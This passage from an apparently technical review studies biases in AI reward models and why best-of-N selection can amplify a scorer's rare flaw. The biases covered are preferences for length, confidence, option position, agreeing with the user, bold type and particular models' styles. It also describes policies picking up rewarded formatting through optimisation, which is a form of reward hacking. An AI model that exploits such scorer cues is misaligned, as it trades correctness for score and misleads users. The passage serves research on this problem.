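| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | −0.01 | +0.07 | +0.30 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | +0.02 | +0.13 | +0.27 |
| Ai2, Llama 8B | +0.03 | −0.06 | +0.37 |

The Ai2 model looks biased towards long answers, biased against them, or almost neutral, depending on the test. The pooled figure is the least relevant to best-of-N because it mixes answers to different prompts. Among ordinary solutions to a maths problem, length seems to have very little effect on the newer models' scores. A correlation near zero can occur despite a bias, for example if long solutions are also wrong more often, but it suggests that length alone determines few choices.

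### Confident and hedged answers

To test for a preference for confidence, the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of a short answer and compared it with the plain version. The questions came from four multiple-choice collections: a version of GSM8K, exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU), general knowledge with plausible wrong options (PlausibleQA) and a mixed set of reasoning tasks (BIG-bench). They argue that a scorer able to answer the question should rank the versions like this:

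$$r(C) \ge r(C+U) \ge r(I+U) \ge r(I)$$

Here $C$ is a correct answer, $I$ is an incorrect one and $U$ is the expression of uncertainty. A hedge may lower a correct answer's score, but not below that of an incorrect answer. It should raise an incorrect answer's score, because it warns the reader.

All five models broke this ordering. Hedging the correct answer lowered their accuracy against a plain wrong answer by 22.6 percentage points on average.

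| Reward model | Drop in accuracy from hedging, in points | Hedged correct answer beats plain wrong one, GSM8K | Hedged correct answer beats plain wrong one, PlausibleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9.4 | 32.0% | 40.1% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 30.6 | 25.4% | 24.4% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 23.1 | 47.1% | 62.8% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 27.1 | 26.5% | 66.8% |
| Ai2, Llama 8B | 22.6 | 35.1% | 77.7% |

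On the maths questions, every model ranked the plain wrong answer above the hedged correct one more than half the time. Skywork's Llama-based model, the most accurate of the five on RewardBench 2, did so almost three quarters of the time. When both answers were wrong, it scored the hedged version higher on only 0.7 percent of maths questions. The Ai2 model was an exception on PlausibleQA, where it scored the hedged wrong answer higher 63 percent of the time.

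These answers show no working, so a scorer has to solve the problem itself, and tone is one of the few other cues it can use. A hedge at the end of a full solution might lower the score less. The test also uses only one phrase, and reward models may react differently to milder ones.

Stated confidence would be a useful cue if a scorer rewarded it only in correct answers. Fein and colleagues tested this by labelling answers as low, medium or high confidence and measuring how the highest-scoring label correlated with whether the reward model ranked the correct answer first. The correlation was 0.35 for Skywork's Llama-based model and 0.27 for Ai2's, but only 0.18 and 0.07 for the two Qwen-based models and zero for DeBERTa. In the better models, the confidence label that scores highest is therefore loosely related to correctness.

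### The order of the options

The researchers also used multiple-choice questions to test the effect of position. They moved the correct option through positions A to D and recorded each model's accuracy at every position. They summarise the variation as 2 to 28 percent, which refers to standard deviations across the four positions, in percentage points. A few of the detailed results are below 2. Accuracies of 20, 20, 76 and 76 percent, for example, would have a standard deviation of 28 points.

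DeBERTa has the highest values and favours the last option. The newer models tend to favour the first option over the last. For the three newer models with 8 billion parameters, the spread was 8 to 11 points on maths and 1 to 5 points on MMLU. When the options appeared in a running sentence without letters, Skywork's Llama-based model was 24 points more accurate on maths if the correct option came first rather than last.

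The order of the options is part of the prompt, so it is the same for every candidate in best-of-N. It can still affect which candidate is selected, because candidates pick different options, and those that pick the option in the favoured position get a score bonus. This bias doesn't apply to prompts without a list of options.

### Agreement with the user

Reward models also tend to favour answers that agree with the user, which is known as sycophancy. Fein and colleagues added a line to the prompt in which the user suggests an answer. The results below include only questions that the reward model got right without a suggestion, so a model that follows a wrong suggestion changes a correct ranking to a wrong one.

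| Reward model | Follows a wrong suggestion | Follows a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 31% | 89% |
| Ai2, Llama 8B | 58% | 99.6% |

DeBERTa sides with the user about equally often whether the user is right or wrong. Its earlier correct rankings were probably largely luck, so there was little knowledge for the user's suggestion to override. The Ai2 model is a clearer case of sycophancy. Its correct rankings almost never change when the user supports the correct answer, but more than half of them do when the user suggests a different one.

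Four of the five models followed users' wrong suggestions most often on maths problems, where a user's opinion should matter least. The Ai2 model followed 76 percent of wrong suggestions on GSM8K and 27 percent on PlausibleQA. The maths may be harder for this model, which would make it more likely to follow the user.

Some deference to users can be justified, because they are often right. On maths questions that the Ai2 model had got wrong, it ranked the right answer first 96 percent of the time after the user made a correct suggestion. Agreement with the user is therefore evidence of correctness as well as a shortcut. This may be why the simple correction that Fein and colleagues try on these reward models works less well for sycophancy than for length or hedging.

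### Which of these preferences are mistakes?

Someone could reasonably object that a scorer is doing its job when it prefers short answers and gives lower scores to answers that say "I'm not entirely sure". Readers may well want short answers, and the phrase can be a way of avoiding the question.

The objection is right about answers that are equally correct. Suppose a scorer gives $a$ points for a correct answer and takes off $b$ points for padding or a hedge. Between two correct answers, any positive $b$ favours the plain one, which many readers would agree with. Between a padded correct answer and a plain wrong one, the scores are $a - b$ and 0, so the correct answer wins only if

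$$b < a$$

Fein and colleagues' main comparisons test this condition. They change only the padding or hedge in the correct answer, which stays correct, and leave the wrong answer the same. If accuracy falls by 25 points, the scorer deducted more for the padding or hedge than it credited for correctness in about a quarter of the problems. A preference for brevity cannot justify this, because no reader wants a wrong solution to a maths problem, even a concise one.

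The same reasoning applies to some of the evidence on hedging. If two answers are equally wrong, the confident one is more likely to mislead, so a scorer that nearly always ranks it higher is hard to defend.

An essay or a piece of advice often has no agreed $a$ to compare with $b$. Fein and colleagues say that trade-offs between length and correctness are harder to measure in open-ended writing. Their within-prompt correlations on AlpacaEval show that some models give slightly higher scores to longer answers, but they don't show whether those answers deserved the higher scores.

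A stricter standard would demand that the score carry no trace of the cue at all. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, write this as

$$r_\theta(x, y) \perp z^{nc}$$

where $z^{nc}$ stands for features, such as length, that do not cause the true reward, and $\perp$ means statistical independence. Taken literally, the condition is too strong, because length often goes with real quality. It makes more sense among answers of equal quality, $r_\theta(x,y) \perp z^{nc} \mid q$, where $q$ is the quality. Correctness is the part of $q$ that is easiest to hold fixed.

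### Lists, bold type and emojis

Formatting is easier to isolate, because removing bold type from an answer leaves its words unchanged. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) collected answers that contained a particular pattern, removed the pattern, and had several scorers compare the two versions, using 200 pairs for each pattern. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the version with the pattern won, counting ties as half a win. A result of 50 means no preference, and with 200 pairs chance alone can easily move it by 7 points either way.

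| Scorer | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link | Opening such as "Sure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo as judge | 90 | 76 | 87 | 81 | 87 | 89 |
| Skywork-Critic | 99 | 89 | 97 | 78 | 75 | 85 |
| FsfairX | 96 | 69 | 15 | 29 | 65 | 60 |
| OffsetBias | 78 | 84 | 28 | 38 | 62 | 31 |
| ArmoRM | 98 | 51 | 55 | 35 | 27 | 29 |

All five models favour bold type, but their other preferences mostly differ. FsfairX heavily penalises emojis, while Skywork-Critic almost always favours them. ArmoRM, which scores several aspects of an answer separately and then combines the scores, is neutral on lists and emojis but prefers bold type 98 percent of the time. OffsetBias, a version of FsfairX that its developers retrained to remove other biases, prefers lists more strongly than the original does.

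People like some of this formatting too. In about 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous models, 7.6 percent of the winning answers contained bold type, against 4.5 percent of the losing ones. For lists, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. In AlpacaEval's comparisons, where GPT-4 is the judge, the gap for bold type was much wider, at 43 against 17 percent. The two sets contain different prompts and models, and stronger models may use more bold type, so the figures don't isolate the judge's preference. But they are consistent with the controlled pairs, in which GPT-4 Turbo favoured every pattern.

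Formatting can also overturn a judgement about content. Zhang and colleagues describe two answers to a question about the shadow of a 60-metre building. Both gave the same correct result, but GPT-4 preferred the second, whose mathematical notation was somewhat more rigorous. When the researchers added bold type to the first answer, GPT-4 preferred that one. They chose this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen.

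A reward model can learn to prefer formatting from very little data. Zhang and colleagues removed every comparison that contained lists or bold type from a training set, then added a few pairs in which the formatted version won. Without the added pairs, the reward model chose the version with a list 51 percent of the time. That rate rose to 71.5 percent when such pairs made up 0.14 percent of the data (about 100 pairs at most), and to 77.5 percent when they made up 0.7 percent. For bold type, adding 0.7 percent of such pairs raised the rate at which the model chose the bold version from 57.5 to 88 percent.

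These few pairs are enough because their two answers differed only in the pattern, and nothing else in the filtered data limits how many points the scorer gives for a list. The same pairs would presumably have much less effect in a training set where lists were common among both winning and losing answers.

Policies then pick up the formatting from the reward model. Zhang and colleagues used a reward model with injected preferences for bold type and lists to select the best of N answers. The share of selected answers with bold type rose from 43 percent for a single sample to 52 percent for the best of 256, and the share with lists rose from 57 to 64 percent.

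Training had a larger effect. The starting policy used bold type in 0.4 percent of its answers and lists in 27 percent. One round of direct preference optimisation on its own ranked answers raised these shares to 4 and 45 percent. In an iterative version with the same total number of prompts, the policy wrote new answers after each round and the reward model ranked them. This raised the shares to 27 percent for bold type and 56 percent for lists.

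Ordinary preference data, without the injected pairs, can evidently cause such an increase too. Other researchers had trained the same starting model in the same iterative way with an untampered reward model, and it ended up using bold type in 41.5 percent of its answers. The training in Zhang and colleagues' experiment also raised the policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval from 10 to 33 percent. Some of that gain is probably real improvement, but the judge on AlpacaEval is GPT-4, whose judgements are also biased towards bold type.

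### Traces of the model that wrote the answer

Language models have recognisable habits of style, and a reward model can learn which habits tend to win. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, studied this with PRISM, a dataset in which about 1,400 people rated answers from 21 language models. They trained the same small reward model 25 times, leaving out a different set of users each time, so that every comparison was in the training data for 20 runs and absent for five. This allowed them to calculate the *counterfactual memorisation* of each comparison:

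$$\text{CM} = \mathbb{E}[\,p \mid \text{in the training data}\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,p \mid \text{left out}\,]$$

where $p$ is the probability that the reward model assigns to the human's choice. If $p$ averages 0.95 with the comparison in the training data and 0.30 without it, then CM is 0.65. The model gets that comparison right only because it has memorised it.

Verhoeven and colleagues then looked for features that predict memorisation. In PRISM, one of the strongest was which models had written the two answers. The reward models were not given the names, so they must have relied on differences in the text. On comparisons they had not trained on, they did much worse when the human had chosen an answer from one of the less popular models. After training on such a comparison, they got it right far more often. They had apparently learned a general ranking of the answer-writing models and memorised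 the exceptions.

Similarly, the reward models correctly predicted unseen choices when people preferred the longer answer or the one that complied with the request. They had to memorise cases where people chose a refusal or a very short reply, sometimes a single word.

The reward models' preference for certain writers partly matches human preferences, because some of the 21 models that wrote the answers are better than others. It becomes a shortcut when a weaker model gives the better answer. In a second dataset, one model wrote all the answers, so the writer could not be a cue. The reward models still had trouble there with unseen comparisons from people with less formal education, nearly all of whom had joined in a separate recruitment wave. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in English proficiency or topics that would explain this.

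These reward models are much weaker than the ones Fein and colleagues tested. They have 1 billion parameters and predict 63 percent of human choices in PRISM, and the researchers deliberately trained them past the point of best accuracy. A check using a 3-billion-parameter model gave similar results. The analysis finds only associations, because the researchers didn't edit answers to sound like another model while keeping the content the same.

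Fein and colleagues found a weaker version of this effect in their five reward models. They measured how typical an answer is of a given language model $m$ compared with nine others:

$$\Delta s_m(x, y) = s_m(y \mid x) - \operatorname{median}_{p \ne m}\, s_p(y \mid x)$$

Here $s_m(y \mid x)$ is the log-probability that model $m$ assigns to the answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. A high value means $m$ assigns the text a higher probability than the other models do. The correlation between this value and the reward was calculated over 4,800 answers to real user requests.

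The average absolute correlation was between 0.08 and 0.12 for each reward model, which corresponds to about 1 percent of the variation in score rankings. Individual correlations went up to 0.37. Text typical of Qwen2.5 7B had the strongest positive correlation in all five reward models, including the two built on Llama, so the pattern is not simply a preference for a reward model's own family. Quality may explain the pattern, since Qwen2.5 7B is fairly capable and text that resembles its output may be better on average. The correlation does not control for quality, so it is weaker evidence of a shortcut than the tests of length and hedging.

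In best-of-N, all the candidates usually come from one policy, so a scorer can't improve its accuracy by favouring models that tend to write better answers. A reward model could therefore be less accurate in use than on a test set that mixes many models. Verhoeven and colleagues' results fit this, since their reward models did worse when one model had written both answers. However, two answers by the same model are also likely to be closer in quality, which makes them harder for any scorer to compare.

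### Fluent steps with errors in them

Process reward models judge each step of the reasoning, which might help them avoid many of these problems. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested two of them, from Qwen and Skywork, on PRM-BiasBench, a benchmark of solutions to maths problems edited in eight ways. Some edits keep the meaning, such as making a step wordier, while others damage the reasoning or its connection to the question. GPT-4o made and checked the edits, and the researchers manually reviewed the pairs with large score changes.

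The table gives the average change in a solution's score. Scores range from 0 to 1. A solution's score is that of its lowest-rated step for Qwen's scorer and that of its last step for Skywork's.

| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Steps reworded | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Steps made wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Steps made shorter | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Numbers in the question changed, solution left alone | −0.85 | −0.45 |
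| Unfounded assumption added to the reasoning | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question replaced with an unrelated one | −0.32 | −0.20 |

Unlike the reward models above, neither scorer is affected much by wording or length. They are less reliable at detecting corrupted solutions. Skywork's scorer lowers the score by only 0.15 on average when a step contains an unfounded assumption. Qwen's scorer tends to either lower the score fully or leave it unchanged. If every score either fell by 1 or stayed the same, Qwen's average change of −0.78 would mean that about one corrupted solution in five kept its original score.

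Some of these edits are milder than they sound. In one example, the added text is "Assuming that a and b are both greater than 20", and the solution carries on as before. If a scorer judges whether the solution will reach the right answer, it is somewhat reasonable for its score not to change. The results for unrelated questions are also uncertain, because the paper's text describes a drop of around 0.8 as typical for Skywork's scorer and almost no change for Qwen's, which is hard to reconcile with the averages. Either way, at least one of the scorers often gives a high score to a solution that answers a different question.

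On other benchmarks, many step scorers approve too many wrong steps. *PRMBench* (2025) reports that two open models recognised over 95 percent of correct steps but only 17 percent of wrong ones on average. A scorer can also reject too many correct steps. In *Socratic-PRMBench* (2025), a Skywork scorer recognised 93 percent of wrong steps but only 23 percent of correct ones, while Qwen's scorer recognised 43 percent of wrong steps and 91 percent of correct ones.

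A scorer's general leniency or strictness need not change its ranking in best-of-N, but it matters more when a system accepts or rejects steps at a fixed threshold. Apart from leniency, neither scorer separates right steps from wrong ones very well at these thresholds. The average of the two rates is 67 percent for Qwen's scorer and 58 percent for Skywork's, where guessing would get 50.

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) traces part of the leniency to the training data. Even a wrong solution often contains many correct steps before its first serious error, so correct steps can outnumber wrong ones. A scorer trained on step labels like these can match most of them by approving any step that looks plausible.

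## Why does choosing from more candidates amplify a small flaw?

If a flaw in the scorer gives a rare wrong answer the highest proxy score, best-of-N returns that answer whenever the policy produces it. Drawing more candidates makes the answer more likely to appear at least once among them.

Suppose half of a policy's outputs are correct, and the scorer ranks every correct output above every wrong one, with a single exception. One output in 100 contains a cue that outscores everything else, and outputs with the cue are always wrong. Best-of-N returns one of them unless all $N$ candidates lack the cue, so the probability is

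$$1 - 0.99^N$$

It returns a correct answer if no candidate has the cue and at least one is correct. The other 49 percent of outputs are ordinary wrong answers, so the probability of returning a correct answer is $0.99^N - 0.49^N$.

| Candidates | Returns an output with the cue | Returns a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50% |
| 2 | 2% | 74% |
| 6 | 5.9% | 92.8% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 90.4% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 36.6% |
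| 1,000 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

Accuracy peaks at six candidates and then falls, while the highest proxy score keeps rising. With 100 candidates, the system does worse than picking an output at random.

The flaw would barely lower the scorer's result on an ordinary benchmark, which usually pairs a correct answer with a wrong one and counts how often the scorer prefers the correct one. Because the cue occurs in 2 percent of the wrong outputs, this scorer gets 98 percent of pairs right. By comparison, the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested got 50 to 85 percent right on maths solutions of ordinary length.

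More candidates amplify the flaw only when some candidates for a prompt contain the cue and others don't. Suppose the cue still occurs in 1 percent of outputs overall, but appears in every output for 1 percent of prompts and nowhere else. The system then fails on those prompts at any $N$. If the cue instead appears in 10 percent of outputs for 10 percent of prompts, the system returns it for 6.5 percent of prompts at $N = 10$ and for at most 10 percent at any $N$.

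### Where the winner comes from

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, give a general formula that covers this example. Rank all the outputs a policy might produce for a prompt by their proxy scores, and let an output's quantile $u$ be the share of outputs that score lower. A random candidate is equally likely to have any quantile between 0 and 1. The chance that all $N$ candidates fall below $u$ is $u^N$, so the winner's quantile has the density $N u^{N-1}$, the derivative of $u^N$. The expected true reward of the winner is then

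$$V(N) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du$$

where $Q(u)$ is the mean true reward of outputs at quantile $u$. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, had earlier used the same density. In the example, $Q$ is 0 up to $u = 0.49$, 1 from there to 0.99, and 0 again at the top. Putting these values into the integral gives $0.99^N - 0.49^N$, as before.

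The formula uses only ranks, not scores. Doubling every score, or squeezing them all between 0 and 1, doesn't change the result as long as the order stays the same.

As $N$ grows, the weight $N u^{N-1}$ concentrates near $u = 1$. The winner's average quantile is $N/(N+1)$. For large $N$, the winner comes from the top $1/N$ of outputs about 63 percent of the time and from the top $3/N$ about 95 percent of the time. With 64 candidates, almost half of all winners come from the top 1 percent. Best-of-N therefore tests the scorer on roughly the top $1/N$ of outputs, while a pairwise benchmark tests it on outputs from the whole range.

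This also limits how much damage a rare flaw can do at small $N$. Gui and colleagues compare two scorers whose $Q$ curves are the same except in the top share $\delta$ of outputs. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, then

$$|V(N) - V'(N)| \le 1 - (1-\delta)^N \le N\delta$$

where $V'$ is the expected true reward with the second scorer. A flaw in the top 0.01 percent can lower accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points with 10 candidates, but it can matter a great deal with 10,000.

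*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives a similar bound for scorers that only accept or reject. When the system picks at random among the accepted candidates, false positives lower its success rate by at most $N$ times the average false-positive rate. With a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent and 10 candidates, the loss is at most 1 percentage point.

A larger $N$ also does less harm with these scorers. Suppose the scorer in the example accepted all correct outputs and all outputs with the cue. About one accepted output in 51 would be wrong, so accuracy would level off at 98 percent. Accuracy collapses in the table only because the scorer ranks outputs with the cue *above* correct ones. A continuous score allows this, whereas an accept-or-reject verdict leaves all accepted outputs tied.

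### When another candidate does harm

A new candidate changes the result only if it beats the current winner. Gui and colleagues use this to calculate the value of adding one more candidate:

$$V(N+1) - V(N) = \int_0^1 u^N (1-u)\, dQ(u)$$

The factor $u^N$ is the probability that the current winner is below quantile $u$, and $1-u$ is the probability that the new candidate is above it. Their product is the probability that the new candidate moves the winner from below $u$ to above it, and $dQ(u)$ is the change in true reward at $u$.

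In the example, $Q$ rises by 1 at $u = 0.49$ and falls by 1 at $u = 0.99$, so the value of another candidate is

$$0.51 \times 0.49^N - 0.01 \times 0.99^N$$

The first term is the benefit of finding a correct answer when none of the earlier candidates was correct. It roughly halves with each added candidate, because the earlier ones are increasingly likely to include a correct answer. The second term is the risk that the new candidate is the first to contain the cue, which stays close to 1 percent over many candidates. The sixth candidate raises accuracy by 0.5 percentage points, and the seventh lowers it by 0.2.

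The weight $u^N(1-u)$ is never negative, so if $Q$ never falls, adding another candidate cannot lower the expected true reward. The expected reward can fall only if, somewhere in the ranking, outputs with higher proxy scores are worse on average than outputs with lower ones. Gui and colleagues prove a stronger result, that $V$ has no more turning points than $Q$, so selection can smooth out a dip in $Q$ but cannot create one.

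A dip in $Q$ in the middle of the ranking may have no visible effect. But if $Q$ falls over a final stretch up to $u = 1$, adding more candidates must eventually do harm. If $Q$ rises to a single peak and then falls, so does $V$, although its peak can be at $N = 1$, in which case selection never helps.

These results also apply to averages over many prompts, but then $Q$ is the average curve. The curves for easy and hard prompts can turn down at different quantiles, so the average curve may have several turning points even if each prompt's curve has only one.

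### Errors that do not depend on quality

Whether $Q$ falls at the top depends on how the scorer errs. In the simplest model, the proxy score $S$ is the true reward $R$ plus a random error $\varepsilon$ that is independent of it:

$$S = R + \varepsilon$$

This error already produces what Khalaf and colleagues call a winner's curse, after auctions in which the winning bid tends to be too high. If correct answers are worth 1, wrong ones 0, and the error has a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring of 100 candidates has an average score above 3, although no answer is worth more than 1. Despite its inflated score, the winner may still be correct far more often than a random output.

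An extremely high score comes from either a correct answer with a large positive error or a wrong answer with an even larger one. If a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong answer 0, a score of 5 requires an error of 4 for a correct answer and 5 for a wrong one. If half of the answers are correct, the odds that an answer with this score is correct are the density of the error at 4 divided by its density at 5.

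The answer depends on the tail of the error distribution, which describes how quickly very large errors become rare. The table compares the Gaussian (the normal bell curve), the Laplace distribution, whose tail falls off exponentially, and Student's t with three degrees of freedom, which has a heavy tail. All three have a scale of 1.

| Score | Chance of being correct, Gaussian error | Laplace error | Student's t error |
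|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 98.9% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

Under a Gaussian, an error of 5 is 90 times rarer than an error of 4, and an error of 10 is about 13,000 times rarer than an error of 9. So the higher the score, the less plausible it is that the answer is wrong. Under a Laplace distribution, an error one unit larger is always about 2.7 times rarer, so a score of 100 is no better evidence that the answer is right than a score of 2. Under a heavy-tailed distribution, errors of 99 and 100 are almost equally likely, so a score that high carries almost no information about whether the answer is right.

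Gui and colleagues express this through the slope of the error's log-density, $\psi(t) = -\frac{d}{dt}\log p_\varepsilon(t)$. For answers worth 0 or 1, the chance of being correct at score $s$ satisfies

$$\text{log-odds}(s) = \text{log-odds of a random answer} + \int_{s-1}^{s} \psi(t)\, dt$$

The limit of $\psi$ for large errors determines what happens at large $N$, provided that true rewards are bounded:

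- If $\psi$ grows without limit, as with Gaussian error, more candidates keep helping, and the true reward approaches its maximum.
- If $\psi$ approaches a positive constant, as with Laplace error, the true reward levels off at a plateau, which is 73 percent in the example.
- If $\psi$ approaches zero, as with any heavy tail, the true reward returns to the average of a random output. There is a downturn if any smaller $N$ did better than that.

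A perfect scorer fails only if every candidate is wrong, so its failure rate shrinks exponentially in the number of candidates, $N$. But if the scorer has Gaussian error, its failure rate shrinks more slowly than any power of $N$.

When errors have heavy tails, accuracy can start to fall early. Gui and colleagues calculate that it peaks at 11 candidates for the Student's t error in the table. The peak is at 5 candidates with one degree of freedom, which gives an even heavier tail, and at 22 to 24 with five. Tripling the size of the errors hardly moves these peaks, but it lowers the peak accuracy.

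Even rare heavy-tailed errors eventually cancel the benefit of choosing from more candidates. Suppose one output in 10,000 has a heavy-tailed error and the rest have Gaussian errors. With 100 candidates, accuracy differs from the purely Gaussian case by at most 1 percentage point. At a large enough $N$, however, nearly all the highest scores come from the heavy-tailed errors, and accuracy returns to the average. Halving the share of these outputs doesn't prevent this, but it roughly doubles the $N$ at which the effect becomes noticeable.

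Heavy-tailed error is also a concern in training. Developers often penalise a policy when its output distribution moves too far from the starting one, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) argue in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the highest rewards are mostly due to error, especially when the error is heavy-tailed, and that this penalty cannot eliminate the problem. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it.

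In this model, where error is independent of quality, the worst result at large $N$ is that accuracy returns to 50 percent, the same as a random pick. In the opening example accuracy fell to zero, so independent error cannot explain that result.

### Competition between right and wrong answers

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) drops the assumption of independence and lets correct and wrong answers have separate score distributions. Best-of-N succeeds if the highest-scoring correct candidate scores above the highest-scoring wrong one, so the result depends on how quickly these two maximum scores grow as N increases.

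Suppose the scores of correct answers are Gaussian with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and those of wrong answers are Gaussian with mean $\mu_w$ and standard deviation $\sigma_w$. The highest of $n$ Gaussian scores is roughly

$$\mu + \sigma\sqrt{2 \ln n}$$

At small $n$ the means matter most. As $n$ grows, the second term takes over, and the group with the larger standard deviation produces the highest scores, even if its mean is lower. This leads to four phases:

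| Higher mean | Larger spread | From one candidate to two | Very many candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Correct answers | Accuracy rises | Approaches 100% |
| Wrong answers | Correct answers | Accuracy falls | Recovers and approaches 100% |
| Correct answers | Wrong answers | Accuracy rises | Turns down and approaches 0% |
| Wrong answers | Wrong answers | Accuracy falls | Approaches 0% |

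The third row is the dangerous one because the results of a small test look encouraging. If the spreads are equal, the group with the higher mean wins at large $n$, which matches the result for independent Gaussian error.

Setting the two maxima equal gives an estimate of the turnover in the third row:

$$\mu_c + \sigma_c\sqrt{2\ln n} = \mu_w + \sigma_w\sqrt{2\ln n} \quad\Rightarrow\quad n^* = \exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

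If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.5, the exponent is $1/(2 \times 0.25) = 2$, and $n^*$ is about 7. If the standard deviations differ by only 0.25, the exponent is 8 and $n^*$ is about 3,000. If they differ by 0.1, $n^*$ is about $5 \times 10^{21}$, which is more candidates than any system will ever sample. A fairly small change in the scorer can therefore determine whether the downturn happens within the number of candidates a system might sample in practice.

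These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates at best. Yano and colleagues warn that their approximation is unreliable at small $n$, and their early-stopping rule never stops before 32 candidates. Calculated numerically, accuracy in the first case (half of the answers correct, standard deviations of 1 and 1.5) peaks at about 65 percent with five candidates. It drops back to 50 percent, where correct and wrong answers are equally likely to win, at roughly 60 candidates. The estimate of 7 is close to the peak but far from this second point.

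### How a shortcut widens the spread

Gui and colleagues find that Gaussian error is harmless, while Yano and colleagues find that Gaussian scores can lead to total failure. Both are right, because they make different assumptions. If the scores of wrong answers are more spread out than those of correct ones, the error is not independent of quality.

Gui and colleagues also analyse this case and reach the same conclusion. When the error's standard deviation $\sigma(r)$ depends on the true reward $r$, the log-probability of an extreme score $s$ is approximately

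$$-\frac{s^2}{2\sigma(r)^2} + \frac{s\,r}{\sigma(r)^2}$$

The true reward increases this in proportion to $s$, but the spread affects it in proportion to $s^2$. At large enough scores the spread therefore matters more, and best-of-N converges on whichever level of quality has the widest errors. If that level is low, the result is worse than a random pick. In one of their simulations, where errors were wider at low quality, the true reward eventually fell as $N$ grew, even though the scorer ranked 83 percent of pairs correctly.

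A shortcut that occurs in some wrong answers widens the spread of their scores. Suppose the scores of wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1, and a cue adds 5 points to 2 percent of them. Their mean rises by only 0.1, which would be hard to notice in an average, but their standard deviation rises from 1 to 1.22. If the scores of correct answers still have a standard deviation of 1, a scorer that was safe at any $N$ now becomes less accurate once $N$ is large enough.

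The formula for $n^*$ would greatly overestimate how many candidates it takes for accuracy to fall below 50 percent. If correct answers originally scored 1 point higher on average, the new means and standard deviations give an $n^*$ of about 4,000, but accuracy is already below 50 percent with 100 candidates. By then an output with the cue has probably appeared, and it usually wins. The formula assumes that scores follow a bell curve, while the shortcut creates a small separate group of very high scores.

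The harm also depends on the cue being more common in wrong answers. Suppose, as in the opening example, that the cue occurs in 1 percent of outputs and outscores everything else, but that half of these outputs are correct and still rank above the wrong ones with the cue. Accuracy is then

$$1 - 0.995^N + 0.99^N - 0.495^N$$

Accuracy rises to 96 percent at seven candidates, falls to 75 percent at around 140, and then recovers. The cue is still as rare and as heavily rewarded as before, but the larger pools usually contain several candidates with the cue, and the scorer can pick a correct one among them. A preference for bold type may follow this pattern if correct and wrong answers use bold type equally often. A preference for confident answers is more dangerous if wrong answers are the more confident ones.

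For answers that are either correct or wrong, one ratio covers all these cases. It is the density of a given score among correct answers divided by its density among wrong answers. If the ratio approaches zero at the highest scores, best-of-N approaches complete failure. If it approaches 1, selection becomes useless, and if it grows without limit, accuracy approaches 100 percent. Gui and colleagues derive this rule without assuming any particular form for the error. In Yano and colleagues' data from real reward models, correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers were often more spread out.

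### What a test with few candidates can predict

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, describe the same problem through the ROC curve, a standard way to plot the errors of a classifier. Every threshold on the proxy score has a false-positive rate $F$, the share of wrong answers above the threshold, and a true-positive rate $T(F)$, the share of correct answers above it. The ROC curve plots $T$ against $F$, starting from the strictest threshold. If a share $\pi$ of the policy's answers is correct, the accuracy of best-of-N is

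$$V(N) = 1 - (1-\pi)\,N\int_0^1 \psi(F)^{N-1}\, dF, \qquad \psi(F) = (1-\pi)(1-F) + \pi\,(1-T(F))$$

Here $\psi(F)$ is the share of all answers below the threshold. It is unrelated to the slope $\psi(t)$ above.

With two candidates, the gain over a single one depends only on $\pi$ and the area $A$ under the curve:

$$V(2) - V(1) = \pi^2 + 2\pi(1-\pi)A - \pi$$

The area $A$ is the probability that a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one, which is what a pairwise benchmark measures. In the opening example, $\pi = 0.5$ and $A = 0.98$, so the gain is 24 percentage points.

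With very many candidates, only the start of the curve matters. If the curve starts at zero with slope $T'(0)$, accuracy approaches

$$\frac{T'(0)\,\pi}{T'(0)\,\pi + (1-\pi)}$$

The slope $T'(0)$ is the ratio of correct to wrong answers at the highest scores, as in Gui and colleagues' rule. In the opening example, the strictest thresholds let through only wrong answers with the cue, so the ROC curve starts flat, and both its slope there and the limit are zero. Dorner and colleagues prove that a downturn can occur only if the ROC curve is not concave, meaning that it gets steeper somewhere as the threshold falls.

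You can infer very little about a curve's slope at one end from the area under it. The four scorers below are nearly the same with one or two candidates. The last has independent Gaussian error, small enough that it also ranks 98 percent of pairs correctly.

| Candidates | Cue only in wrong answers | Cue equally common in both | Accepts or rejects | Gaussian error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
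| 2 | 74.0% | 74.5% | 74.5% | 74.0% |
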